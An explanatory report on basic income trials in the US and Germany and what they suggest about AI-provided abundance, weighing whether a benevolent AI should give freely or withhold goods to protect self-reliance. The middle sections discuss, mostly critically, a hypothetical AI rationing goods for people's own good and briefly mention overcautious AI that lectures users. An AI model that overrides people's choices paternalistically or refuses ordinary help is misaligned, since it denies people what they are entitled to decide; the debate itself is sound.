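# What cash transfer experiments reveal about AI-provided abundance and human agency

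## The question and the main experiments

In a cash transfer experiment, researchers give money to a randomly chosen group of people and compare how they live afterwards with how people who received none live. Most of these experiments began as research on poverty and welfare policy, but they also bear on AI-provided abundance, a possible future in which AI systems produce most goods and services and people receive what they need without having to work for it. Whether that would leave people freer or merely idle depends partly on how free resources affect people, and the cash experiments are among the few studies that have tested this.

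In January 2016 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and now runs the AI company OpenAI, offered to fund such an experiment. In the blog post announcing the offer, *Basic Income*, Altman (2016) asked, "Do people sit around and play video games, or do they create new things?" He also wanted to know whether people would be happy and fulfilled, and whether they would create more economic value than they received. He expected technology to keep eliminating traditional jobs while creating enormous wealth, and he was fairly confident that some national version of basic income would follow.

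The plan at that point was five years of payments and one full-time researcher. Four months later Altman (2016), in *Moving Forward on Basic Income*, reported more than 1,000 applications for the job, which went to Elizabeth Rhodes, who had just finished a doctorate in social work and political science. The eventual study was narrower than the original idea. It paid only people on low incomes, for three years, and gave them less than most Americans would need to live on. When the first results came out, Ludden (2024), in *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid*, noted that other experiments and policy proposals had also shifted from payments for everyone towards payments for poorer households.

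In 2026 payments for everyone came back into the debate, largely because people who run AI companies proposed them as an answer to automation. The Washington Times (2026) reported an April post in which Elon Musk called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government". Musk expects AI and robots to produce so many extra goods that the payments would not cause inflation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a more conditional case in June. He argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently cuts the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income. He added that people also need meaning, purpose and agency, which he considers ultimately more important than income but does not think policy can directly supply. Altman raised a similar concern when he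 asked about video games.

Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough and would rather give citizens an ownership stake in what AI produces, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). The economist Ioana Marinescu gave Fortune (2026) another, more mundane argument for cash. Unemployment insurance depends on a record of past work, she said, and nobody knows how many people AI will put out of a job, or for how long.

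### The basic terms

An unconditional cash transfer is money given with no requirements on how the recipient spends it or what they do. A one-off gift of $500 counts, but a payment that stops when a child misses school does not.

A guaranteed income is a regular, unconditional payment to a selected group, usually people on low incomes, and often lasts for a fixed period. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) describes one of the largest American examples, which gave 3,202 people in Los Angeles $1,000 a month for a year.

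A universal basic income goes to every member of a community, whatever their income or work. Andrew Yang, a 2020 US presidential candidate, proposed $1,000 a month for every adult. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026), published by the Basic Income Earth Network, adds that the money must go to individuals, so a single cheque to a family would not qualify. Alaska comes close with the yearly dividend it pays all residents from its permanent fund, though the amount varies with oil revenue. The most important experiments below all tested guaranteed incomes, even where their funders had a universal one in mind.

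A randomised controlled trial assigns people by chance to receive a treatment or not, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the treatment. The people who don't receive it form the control group, which shows what would have happened without the treatment. In the trial that grew out of Altman's offer, each of the 3,000 participants had a one-in-three chance of getting the larger payment, and the control group was the 2,000 who got $50 a month instead. Wages for low-paid Americans were rising fast at the time, so a researcher who watched only the people getting the larger payment could easily have credited the cash with gains that everyone was making.

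Surveys use different scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people differ on a scale. If life satisfaction is scored from 1 to 11 and has a standard deviation of two points, a gain of half a point is 0.25 SD. On a bell-shaped distribution, a gain of 0.3 SD would move someone from the middle to about the 62nd percentile, which is a real but modest change.

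### The OpenResearch trial

Altman helped fund the American trial, and OpenResearch, a non-profit he backed, led the research. Two other non-profits handed out the money, one in ten counties of Texas around Dallas and one in nine counties of Illinois around Chicago. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the design in detail. Participants were aged 21 to 40, with household incomes of at most 300% of the federal poverty line in 2019, and most were well below that limit. Household income averaged about $29,900, so $12,000 a year raised it by 40%. At the start, 58% of participants had a job and 57% had children at home.

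Most participants answered a letter offering "$50 or more" a month. All 3,000 enrolled on $50 a month before the researchers drew the 1,000 who would get $1,000. This order makes the comparison more trustworthy, because people likely to lose interest early could drop out before the draw, and nobody decided whether to join based on which group they were in. Payments ran from November 2020 to October 2023, and the organisers repeatedly reminded participants that the payments would stop.

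Extra income can disqualify a poor American household from benefits, which would have made the results harder to interpret. The organisers therefore excluded people who received federal disability benefits or lived in publicly subsidised housing. Illinois passed a law that protected food stamps, cash welfare, childcare help, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and energy assistance. In Texas, only Medicaid and energy assistance were protected.

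The researchers interviewed participants after about 18 and 30 months, with response rates of 97% and 96%. They held the later round some months before the last payment to avoid capturing how people prepared for the payments to end. They also used monthly online surveys, time diaries on a phone app and employers' reports to state agencies. The employers' reports do not depend on participants' memory or willingness to respond, but they miss some freelance work, and the researchers could match them to only about five in eight participants. When averaging results over time, Vivalt and colleagues gave more weight to the later rounds, as they had registered in advance, so their main figures mostly describe 2022 and 2023 rather than the worst of the pandemic.

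### The German basic income trial

In August 2020 the charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("my basic income"), which campaigns for a basic income and is funded by private donations, invited people in Germany to sign up for a trial with the research institute DIW Berlin. More than two million did. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) describes how under 1,700 of them were selected. The sample was limited to people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had a net income between 1,100 and 2,600 euros a month. It excluded anyone on long-term unemployment benefit, because the state would have cut the benefit by up to the full value of the payments.

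The researchers then sorted people who had completed a first survey into blocks of 32, matched on income, health, politics and much else, and randomly chose two from each block to receive the money. With 53 blocks and one extra place, there were 107 recipients and 1,580 controls. Recipients got 1,200 euros a month, tax-free, from spring 2021 to spring 2024. Everyone answered a survey every six months during the programme, and the researchers followed up 6 and 18 months after the last payment, which few other trials have done.

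No recipient dropped out during the three years, but completing the surveys was the only condition for receiving the payments. Controls earned 10 euros per survey and a 30-euro bonus for completing all six, which 71% did. Bohmann and colleagues looked for signs that the controls who dropped out differed from those who stayed, and found none.

The small number of recipients is a more serious limit. To measure an effect, the researchers took each person's change since the first survey, divided it by the standard deviation of the first-survey scores, and compared recipients with controls within each block. On their main index of mental health and wellbeing, the standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance) was 0.077 SD. An estimate much below 0.15 SD would therefore have been hard to distinguish from zero, so the trial was unlikely to detect small effects.

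### The two trials side by side

| | OpenResearch trial | German basic income trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Aged 21 to 40, household income up to 300% of the poverty line; 58% in work | Aged 21 to 40, living alone on 1,100 to 2,600 euros a month; about 94% in work |
| Numbers | 1,000 recipients, 2,000 controls | 107 recipients, 1,580 controls |
| How much | $1,000 a month (controls $50) | 1,200 euros a month (controls survey fees only) |
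| Share of prior household income | About 40% on average | 46% to 110% |
| Household or individual | One payment into a household of three, on average | One payment to one person living alone |
| How long | Three years, 2020 to 2023 | Three years, 2021 to 2024 |
| Response rates | 97% at 18 months, 96% at 30 months | Every recipient in all six surveys; 71% of controls in all six |
| Safety net | Thinner, and different in the two states | Largely universal health insurance and broad social protection |

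The two sums look similar, but $1,000 shared among three people is about $333 each. The Americans were also poorer, less often employed and more exposed to medical bills. These differences matter because the trials had different results, most sharply on mental health. Each trial chose at random who got the money, but chance did not determine whether participants lived in the United States or Germany. Any explanation of why the results differ therefore has to be inferred from people's circumstances, and is less secure than the results themselves.

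### The wider evidence

Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute think tank counted 122 guaranteed income pilots that began in the United States between 2017 and 2025. The pilots paid a total of about $481 million to about 41,000 people. The average pilot offered $616 a month for a year and a half.

Much less of this evidence is usable than the totals suggest. Only 52 of the pilots had published results for individuals, 35 of those used random assignment, and 30 of the 35 reported effects on employment. Half of the 30 had 151 recipients or fewer, too few to detect a modest change in how many people work. Dropout was also high. Among the 26 pilots for which Corinth and Mayhew could calculate it, an average of 37% of participants had left the data by the end, and the big Los Angeles pilot lost 55%. If people whose lives are going badly stop answering more often in one group than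 in the other, the estimated effect can be too high or too low. Some evaluators also counted unpaid care at home as employment. The OpenResearch trial had a large sample, a long run and very little dropout, so this report gives it more weight than any dozen of the smaller pilots.

The largest body of evidence comes from low- and middle-income countries. A 2024 meta-analysis (a pooled statistical summary of many studies) by Tommaso Crosta, Dean Karlan and colleagues covered 115 studies of 72 unconditional cash programmes there. These studies are a good guide to how cash affects severe poverty but a weaker guide to Altman's question, since money that feeds a hungry household may affect a person's ambitions quite differently from money that tops up a German salary. Vivalt and colleagues are similarly wary of applying such findings to the United States.

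### What a trial of this kind can show

A well-run trial can show how a given sum affected its recipients on average. Recipients and controls lived through the same pandemic and inflation, so neither can explain a difference between the two groups. Such a trial is much more informative than a comparison of people who happen to be rich with people who happen to be poor.

We can learn much less from these trials about a permanent change in how everyone lives. A recipient who knows the money will stop in October 2023 has a strong reason to keep a job, and Bohmann and colleagues accept that a longer programme might reduce work by more than theirs did. A thousand people scattered over nineteen counties also can't change what their neighbours think of someone who doesn't work, but Corinth and Mayhew expect that a permanent payment to everyone could well do so. The trials can't show effects on prices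 for the same reason, and Altman had excluded the cost of living from his study from the start. They also didn't test the effects of taxes to fund the payments, as donors covered much of the American cost and all of the German cost. Employers were still looking for staff throughout both trials, and Altman expected technology to change that.

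## Two views of what a benevolent AI should do

Suppose an AI system could supply people with food, housing, medical care and most other things they want, and that it aimed only to benefit them. It could provide everything freely, or it could hold some of it back so that people still had reasons to learn, work and look after one another. Each policy has serious defenders, though few of them had cash payments in mind and some were not writing about AI. Cash trials can help with the factual part of their disagreement, but not with the part about values.

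### The case for giving freely

1. Most people use extra resources well, judged by their own standards.
2. Extra resources widen the options a person really has.
3. Withholding resources from competent adults for their own good, without their consent, is paternalism, and paternalism of that kind is wrong.
4. An AI that can produce plenty loses little by sharing it. Unless the goods would endanger other people, the recipients' own good is therefore its only possible reason for holding back.

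Therefore a benevolent AI should give freely.

The objection to paternalism goes back to John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over a competent adult against that person's will only to prevent harm to others: "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." His reasons were partly practical. People know their own circumstances better than officials do and care about them more, so officials who interfere for someone's benefit will often get it wrong. But Mill allowed a passer-by to seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there was no time for a warning, because that person doesn't want to fall into the river.

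Mill's objection to compulsion doesn't by itself establish a duty to give, since a neighbour who doesn't buy you a car hasn't compelled you to do anything. Withholding looks more like compulsion when the one who withholds controls nearly everything. If AI systems ran the farms and factories, their refusal would determine what people could have, much as a legal ban does. The case against withholding would also be stronger if citizens held a stake in what AI produces, as Altman now prefers, because an AI that kept back their share for their own good would be keeping their property.

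Mill's practical reasons might also weaken, because an AI system with ten years of someone's messages could perhaps predict their regrets better than they could. Supporters of giving freely would then have to rely on Mill's other argument, that a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, even if a wiser adviser would arrange it differently.

The claim about options comes from the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. Sen argued that income is a poor measure of how well someone's life is going, because people differ in what they can do with it. He used the term "functionings" for the things a person does or is, such as eating well or moving about freely. A person's capability is the range of functionings they could choose. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but has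 the option to eat. Nussbaum added a list of ten central capabilities and argued that a decent society owes everyone a minimum of each. The list includes health, bodily safety, practical reason, play, ties to other people and some control over one's surroundings, so free goods would supply only part of it.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turned this approach into a formal model of what it takes for an AI system to assist someone. They write *x* for a person's resources, *c* for the personal characteristics that let the person use them, and *s* for the relevant conditions of the society. A pattern of use, *f*, turns resources into functionings, *b*:

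*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

The person can choose from a set of attainable resources, *X*, and a set of ways to use them, *F*. Their freedom, *Q*, consists of every combination of functionings they could reach that way:

*Q* = { *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*) : *x* ∈ *X*, *f* ∈ *F* }

London and Heidari give the example of a two-storey house, which provides safe shelter for someone with strong legs but less of it for an older owner whose legs have weakened. Similarly, a payment enlarges *X*, but how much that adds to *Q* depends on the recipient's health and skills and on what there is to buy nearby.

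London and Heidari require more than a larger *Q*. Assistance in their sense must help people pursue projects that matter to their own freedom or wellbeing. Without that condition, they argue, a well-meant attempt to fix what someone lacks can turn into paternalism or domination. They also set a minimum for each sphere of life instead of measuring the whole on a single scale, so an AI couldn't make up for leaving someone friendless by making them rich.

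The remaining claim, that people use resources well by their own standards, is the most factual of the four and the one that cash trials test most directly. A recipient who cuts back from two jobs to one and spends the evenings with a child may be using the money very well by those standards, even if an employment survey records only less work. But Sen also warned that people who have been poor for a long time often scale down their hopes to what they can get, so their own standards may be low.

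### The case for protecting self-reliance

1. People need competence and purpose, and they get both from effort with real stakes.
2. Free provision removes the stakes.
3. People who depend on a provider lose the power to refuse it.
4. These losses harm people more than the extra goods help them.

Therefore a benevolent AI should hold back enough that people keep providing for themselves.

Mill shared some of this concern. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) he asked how society could give the poor the help they needed with "the smallest encouragement to undue reliance on it". He proposed guaranteeing relief but keeping it less attractive than supporting oneself.

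The worry can be stated in London and Heidari's notation, which treats a person's characteristics, *c*, as fixed at any one time. If *c* instead depends on what the person has had to do over the years, free provision would enlarge *X* but could leave *Q* smaller than it was at the start, by letting skill and motivation decline. The algebra can't determine whether *c* does decline, or by how much.

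The usual psychological support for this view is self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards. They hold that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (acting in ways one endorses), competence (being effective at challenging tasks) and relatedness (closeness to others). An AI that did every difficult task would leave people few chances to become competent at anything.

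However, the theory gives less support to withholding than it first appears to. A climber or a chess player can meet the need for competence without any financial stake in the result. Keeping people short of goods so that they will practise also conflicts with their need for autonomy. The best-known experiments in this tradition concern conditional rewards. When Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 of them in 1999, they found that people who got a tangible reward for doing an interesting task were later less inclined to do it for its own sake. Rewards that didn't depend on the task had no such effect, and unconditional cash is much closer to these.

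Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, explored what a very good future would be like to live in. He did this in a series of online essays on what he called Fun Theory, most of them from the winter of 2008 to 2009. He argued that a button that instantly wins a video game doesn't improve the game, and that life shouldn't always get easier either, though better challenges should replace tedious ones. In one essay he discussed Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines called Minds run a society of total abundance. Yudkowsky complained that the humans in it are hangers-on, because the Minds do everything that matters.

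Letting people decline the help wouldn't fully solve this, in his view, because an unused option can still do harm. A game that always displays an easier route is less fun even for players who refuse to take it. Yudkowsky preferred a world with better background rules, which people could understand and use to shape their own future, to one with a helper who answers requests. He didn't conclude that a powerful AI should ration goods. His evidence consists of games, fiction and the reader's intuitions, and it bears mainly on what to do once the drudgery is gone, so it provides little reason not to pay a poor family's rent.

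Miya Perry, a psychology researcher and executive coach, argues in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* (2023) that people who want such a machine start from the belief that humans are too stupid or too evil to decide their own fate. Perry says projects built on this belief reduce human agency, whether or not anyone means them to. Perry gives small examples, such as sitting behind a self-driving car that is too cautious to turn right at a red light, or asking a chatbot about politics and getting a lecture.

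Perry also denies that more material options are enough to make someone freer. Someone who keeps seeking out harsh, judgmental friends may spend years around kind people without noticing their offers of friendship. Perry thinks it would help to change what the person can imagine choosing. The essay describes a chatbot diary that gives an unhappy young man no advice but asks what his bad evenings have in common, until he recognises a pattern in his own thinking.

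This argument rests on coaching experience rather than data, and it doesn't favour withholding abundance. An AI that kept people short of goods to strengthen their characters would be acting on the low opinion of humans that Perry objects to. The essay is better evidence of a gap in the case for giving freely, since a person's material options can grow while the options they can see stay the same.

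Unlike the points above, the claim about refusal doesn't depend on psychology. Even a skilled and highly motivated person can't refuse a provider who controls the only food supply. Political philosophers call this exposure to another's will "domination." It is a reason to worry more about a sole supplier than about free goods themselves. A secure legal right to the goods, or several competing suppliers, might reduce domination more than withholding the goods would.

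### When effort has no use

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme version of the problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which describes a well-governed society with every physically feasible technology. He distinguishes two ways human effort could become redundant there. In the shallower one, machines do all the paid work and people turn to hobbies, exercise, study and raising children. In the deeper one, those activities also lose much of their point, because a drug keeps people fit without exercise, a machine can put knowledge into their brains without study, and robots look after their children better than they do.

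Supporters of self-reliance can conclude from this that leisure might not restore purpose, because many hobbies have a practical side that people may care about more than they realise. But the argument also counts against self-reliance. In Bostrom's deeper case, people lose purpose because the machines are so capable, and they remain just as capable if they stop giving things away. Someone who digs a vegetable plot because the AI has cut off the food supply could really go hungry, but the digging is still an exercise that the AI has set.

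Much of what Bostrom says also supports the other side. He thinks pleasure would survive, along with rich experience and activities that people value for their own sake. People could set themselves goals, as they do in sport, and keep purposes that depend on other people, such as honouring a tradition or keeping a promise. If a friend wants a song that you wrote yourself, no machine can supply it. He accepts that some things might be lost, including the sense that the world badly needs your help. Whether that loss justifies keeping a world in need of help is a question of value, but the case for doing so seems hard to make to the people whose needs would go unmet.

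### A rich parent and an adult child

In a more ordinary case, a parent with unlimited wealth has a thirty-year-old daughter who runs a small bakery and rents a flat. Someone who favours giving freely would offer her a large income for life and let her decide. Someone who wants to protect self-reliance might pay for a medical emergency but would otherwise leave her to make the bakery work.

Whether the parent should help depends largely on what the daughter has asked for. If she asks for help with the rent and the parent refuses for the sake of her character, the parent is overruling her judgment about her own life. If she has asked the parent not to bail her out because she wants to know whether she can manage alone, sending money overrules her. So a gift can be paternalistic too. If she has said nothing, an offer looks better than either a silent refusal or a surprise deposit. But once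 she knows the money is there, a bad month at the bakery is no longer the same test, which was Yudkowsky's point about the easy route. She may also ask for the money at thirty and regret it at fifty.

Now suppose the parent can stop the payments at any time. The daughter has a reason to turn up for Sunday lunch and keep quiet about politics, even if the parent never makes a threat. If she lets her trade lapse and the money stops ten years later, she will have the resources she started with but worse skills, and so fewer options than if she had never received anything. An irrevocable gift, with the capital in her own name, removes most of that danger. But it also removes the stakes more completely, since she will never need to earn again. The self-reliance camp's two main worries therefore conflict, because the security that protects her power to refuse also removes the pressure that keeps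 her in practice. A benevolent AI could not fully satisfy both by adjusting how much it gives.

The last detail to change is whether anyone still needs her work. As long as the neighbourhood wants her bread, she can take her parent's money and keep baking for people who would miss her if she stopped. If machines bake better bread for almost nothing, her customers leave, and withholding the money makes her poor without bringing them back. The AI could restore her usefulness by declining to bake, which is a more serious proposal than withholding cash, but then everyone else pays more for worse bread so that she can have a purpose. Withholding money makes most sense while human work still has buyers, and under AI-provided abundance much of that work might have none.

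### What developers tell their models

AI companies have begun to write down their own answers, though these cover single conversations and not how a whole economy's output should be distributed. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and on October 29, 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presented the change as a response to models that take more consequential actions. One of the values is human agency, which OpenAI uses to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

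A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes what this means in practice. If a request conflicts with the user's goal of learning a skill, GPT (OpenAI's name for the model) should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it with GPT. It should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. It should also encourage users' ties with other people where that fits their goals, and not replace those ties.

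In one of the document's examples, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to place the order immediately or to refuse. GPT should ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would like to wait a little before deciding.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the reasoning behind this approach, which is that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". GPT may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of that regret as the user's decision. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases. The cake example seems open to that complaint, since asking about one dessert takes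 only a few seconds. It is much less clear what GPT should do when a student who has never mentioned wanting to write well asks it to write a thousandth essay.

Anthropic's guidance is similar in spirit but relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells the company's model, Claude, to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and to give weight to their long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic". It also says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply supply it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in their interest. If someone relies on Claude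 for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

Both companies thus start close to giving freely and make exceptions on grounds that the recipient would accept. These exceptions are risky because an AI often has to guess what a person would want on reflection. Askell and colleagues' test requires Claude to guess when the person hasn't said, and a bad guess will either foster a dependence the person would regret or hold back help they wanted. Written guidance also doesn't guarantee behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

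OpenAI's position is that an AI shouldn't be the one to choose between giving and holding back. In a March 2026 explanation of the Spec, OpenAI described benefiting humanity as the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously", partly because it values human autonomy. Companies, governments and voters would still have to make the choice. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, addressed part of it on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and they treated this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit is closer to Yudkowsky's wish to keep people from becoming hangers-on than to rationing goods.

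### What a cash trial can settle

Cash trials could challenge one of the two arguments more than the other. Most people who receive $1,000 a month still have plenty to work for, so if the payments don't damage their motivation, a defender of self-reliance can reply that recipients still had a lot at stake. Clear damage from such a small sum would be much harder for the other side to explain. In the table, the testable rows give the result each side should expect, and the value rows give each side's position.

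| Premise | Kind | Giving freely | Protecting self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use resources well by their own standards | Testable | Recipients spend on things they still endorse later | Recipients often regret how they used the money |
| Resources widen real options | Testable | More people move, study, or leave bad jobs | Choices change little, despite the extra money |
| Free provision reduces effort | Testable | Work falls little, and the freed time goes to things people value | Work falls clearly, and by more as time passes |
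| Competence and purpose need real stakes | Partly testable, since small payments leave most stakes in place | Purpose and mental health hold steady or improve | Both decline, most of all among people who cut back their work |
| Recipients come to depend on the payments | Partly testable, by following people after the payments end | Former recipients do at least as well as controls | Former recipients do worse than controls |
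| Paternalism towards competent adults is wrong | Value | Yes, even when the provider knows best | Not always, if it protects abilities people need |
| Withholding a gift can be paternalism | Value | Yes, above all when the provider controls most goods | No, unless the recipient already had a claim to the goods |
| Achievement through one's own effort has special worth | Value | People may decide this for themselves | Yes, and a good provider should protect it |
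| Being unable to refuse a provider is bad even if the provider never abuses its power | Value | Perhaps, but poverty also leaves people unable to refuse | Yes |

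## Whether unconditional money reduces work

Most economists expect people to work slightly less when they have more money, because people use extra income to get more of the things they like, including free time. A cleaner who earns $15 an hour and starts receiving $1,000 a month can still earn $15 by working another hour, but that $15 now matters less to her. The income effect is the change in how much people work when they have more money but the reward for an extra hour stays the same.

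Benefits that shrink as earnings rise give people another reason to work less. If the cleaner loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns, an extra hour brings her only $7.50. Her response to that lower reward is called the substitution effect, and it can also draw people into work when working pays more. An American experiment called Paycheck Plus offered low-paid adults a tax credit only if they worked. Vivalt and colleagues note that it raised employment in New York by two to three percentage points in its second and third years.

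Unconditional cash doesn't change what an extra hour of work pays, so there is no substitution effect to complicate the result. The money could still help some people work more, for instance by paying for childcare or a car repair, so a trial measures the net effect on work.

Researchers summarise that balance with two measures. The income elasticity of employment is the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in income. In the OpenResearch trial, the payments raised household income by 40%, and employment fell by 4.1 percentage points from about 58%, a drop of roughly 7%. Dividing 7 by 40 gives an elasticity of about -0.18, so a 10% rise in income would go with a fall of nearly 2% in the number of people working. The marginal propensity to earn is the change in earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income. If people earn $20 less for every $100 they are given,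 it is -0.20, and they end up $80 better off.

### The American results

In July 2024, researchers on the OpenResearch trial reported that labour market participation had fallen by 2 percentage points and individual income by about $1,500 a year. Many summaries still quote those numbers, but later revisions replaced them with larger ones. In the latest, from January 2026, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that participation fell by 4.1 percentage points and that individual income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower than in the control group. Participants worked one to two hours less per week.

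The employment estimate depends heavily on who supplies the data. Participants' survey answers imply a fall of 2.3 points, employers' reports to state agencies imply 6.6, and the preferred estimate of 4.1 combines the two. Some of the gap could come from people moving into freelance or temporary jobs that the agencies don't see, but the surveys showed no sign of this. The fall was probably real, but the combined estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points, so anything from about 1 to 7 points is plausible.

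Recipients got $950 a month more than controls, or $11,400 a year. Their $1,800 loss of income was therefore about 16 cents per extra dollar. For the whole household the loss was about 28 cents, because other people at home also earned less.

That household figure is rougher. Participants gave a single number for their household's income, which implied a loss of $4,300 a year, or 38 cents per dollar. The same kind of question had overstated participants' own losses compared with more detailed questions, so Vivalt and colleagues scaled the household figure down in proportion, to about $3,200. The evidence on partners' hours is consistent with the income figures. Participants and their partners together worked about 2.5 hours a week less, and participants accounted for only about half of that. Only a third of participants lived with a partner, so those partners probably cut back by more than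 the participants did. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the result is not statistically significant after they correct for testing many outcomes at once.

In the phone diaries, which participants filled in by 15-minute blocks, work fell by about 1.4 hours a week, or 12 minutes a day. Leisure rose most, and travel other than commuting also increased. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small changes in childcare, exercise, job hunting and self-improvement. Participants spent about as much time as before with friends, with children and alone, and the only noticeable change in company was slightly less time with their boss. This partly answers Altman's question about video games. On average, people relaxed a little more, and there was no visible surge in making things.

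The cash did not appear to lead to better jobs. A person with an extra $1,000 a month can afford to turn down a bad offer, and spells without work did get longer, by 0.8 months from an average of 7.8. But when the researchers asked employed participants 35 questions about pay, benefits, stability and daily life at work, they found no improvement. Hourly wages were 13 cents lower, and the data rule out a rise of more than 58 cents. Recipients were more likely to apply for a job, but they sent fewer applications.

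Recipients were also more interested in starting a business, but they did not clearly start more of them. Those they started were small. One person, for example, bought a vending machine for an apartment block. The researchers had asked economists to forecast the results, and the economists came close on the fall in work but were too optimistic about wages and education.

Most of the fall in work came from people leaving or not entering a main job, rather than dropping a second one. Inflexible hours may be part of the reason. At the start, 44% of participants with jobs said they wanted to work more or fewer hours than they did, and someone who wants 30 hours but can only get 40 or none may choose none. The cuts appeared larger among people in their twenties, people without a degree and people above the poverty line. These comparisons are only suggestive, but the larger cut among people above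 the poverty line fits what happens elsewhere.

The effect also kept growing past the first two years, as a defender of self-reliance would predict. Towards the end, recipients began to catch up with the control group and looked harder for work, presumably because they knew the money was about to stop.

### The German results

*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to the German trial, seems at first to contradict all this. It uses social security records for 99 of the 107 recipients and 1,278 of the controls. Compared with the year before the trial, the share in work fell by 4.5 points among recipients and 4.2 points among controls, a difference of 0.3 points. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* lists the headline "kein Rückzug vom Arbeitsmarkt" (no withdrawal from the labour market).

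That claim is stronger than a trial with 99 recipients can support. A four-point change in employment would be only about four people. The standard error was 2.5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of nearly 5. That range includes the American fall of 4.1 points. If the payments had reduced German employment by that much, the trial would have had less than a 40% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the true fall would have had to be about 7 points. Bernhard and colleagues report the ±5-point range, but they also write that "nobody entered unemployment because of the basic income", which an average from 99 people cannot establish.

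"No reduction" also describes only whether people had a job. Recipients' working hours rose by 1.4 a week over the trial, while those of controls rose by 2.8, so the payments appear to have reduced hours by about 1.3 a week. The American figure was almost the same, though the German result could be due to chance. Full-time work fell by 5 percentage points and part-time work rose by 3, but neither change was statistically significant. With income tax and employees' insurance contributions added back, the fall in pay was about 120 euros a month, or 10 cents for each euro received. American recipients' own loss was 16 cents per dollar.

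The results of the two trials may not differ much. The clearest difference is that Americans tended to leave work, while Germans, if they responded at all, tended to go part-time. German law may help explain this, since employees of firms with more than 15 staff can generally demand shorter hours after six months in the job. The German response also looks smaller relative to the money. The payment was worth more than 60% of the average recipient's net income, so a cut of 1.3 hours implies an elasticity of hours of about -0.06, against -0.16 in the American trial. Almost everyone in the German sample already had a job, and none lived with a partner who might also cut back.

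Bernhard and colleagues found that recipients were, if anything, slightly more likely than controls to stay with the same employer. Recipients reported sending about 1.0 job applications in the previous six months, compared with 1.5 among controls, and spent less time looking. The researchers had expected recipients to change jobs more. In their model, workers care about both pay and whatever else makes a job pleasant, such as interesting work or a short commute. Each extra euro matters less to someone with a basic income, so recipients should be readier to accept lower pay for a more pleasant job. Three years of payments didn't lead recipients to better jobs in either country, which counts against the claim that unconditional money lets people leave bad jobs for good ones.

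### Why summaries of the American pilots disagree

Summaries of the smaller American pilots reach nearly opposite conclusions. Across the 30 randomised pilots that reported employment, Corinth and Mayhew found an average rise in employment of 0.8 percentage points. In the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, which together had 55% of all recipients, they found an average fall of 3.2 points.

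| Pilot | Recipients | Total paid to each | Change in employment | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (BIG:LEAP) | 3,202 | $12,000 | -4 points | -0.14 |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | $2,700 | +0.2 points | 0.02 |
| OpenResearch trial | 1,000 | $36,000 | -4.1 points | -0.18 |
| Compton, California | 695 | $12,000 | -5 points | -0.41 |

The average of +0.8 gives a pilot with 100 recipients the same weight as the one in Los Angeles. In a typical small pilot, with around 150 recipients and 175 controls, chance alone can easily move the estimated effect by 11 points in either direction. The results range from a fall of 19 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 in Denver, and payments of $500 or $1,000 a month are unlikely to have caused both.

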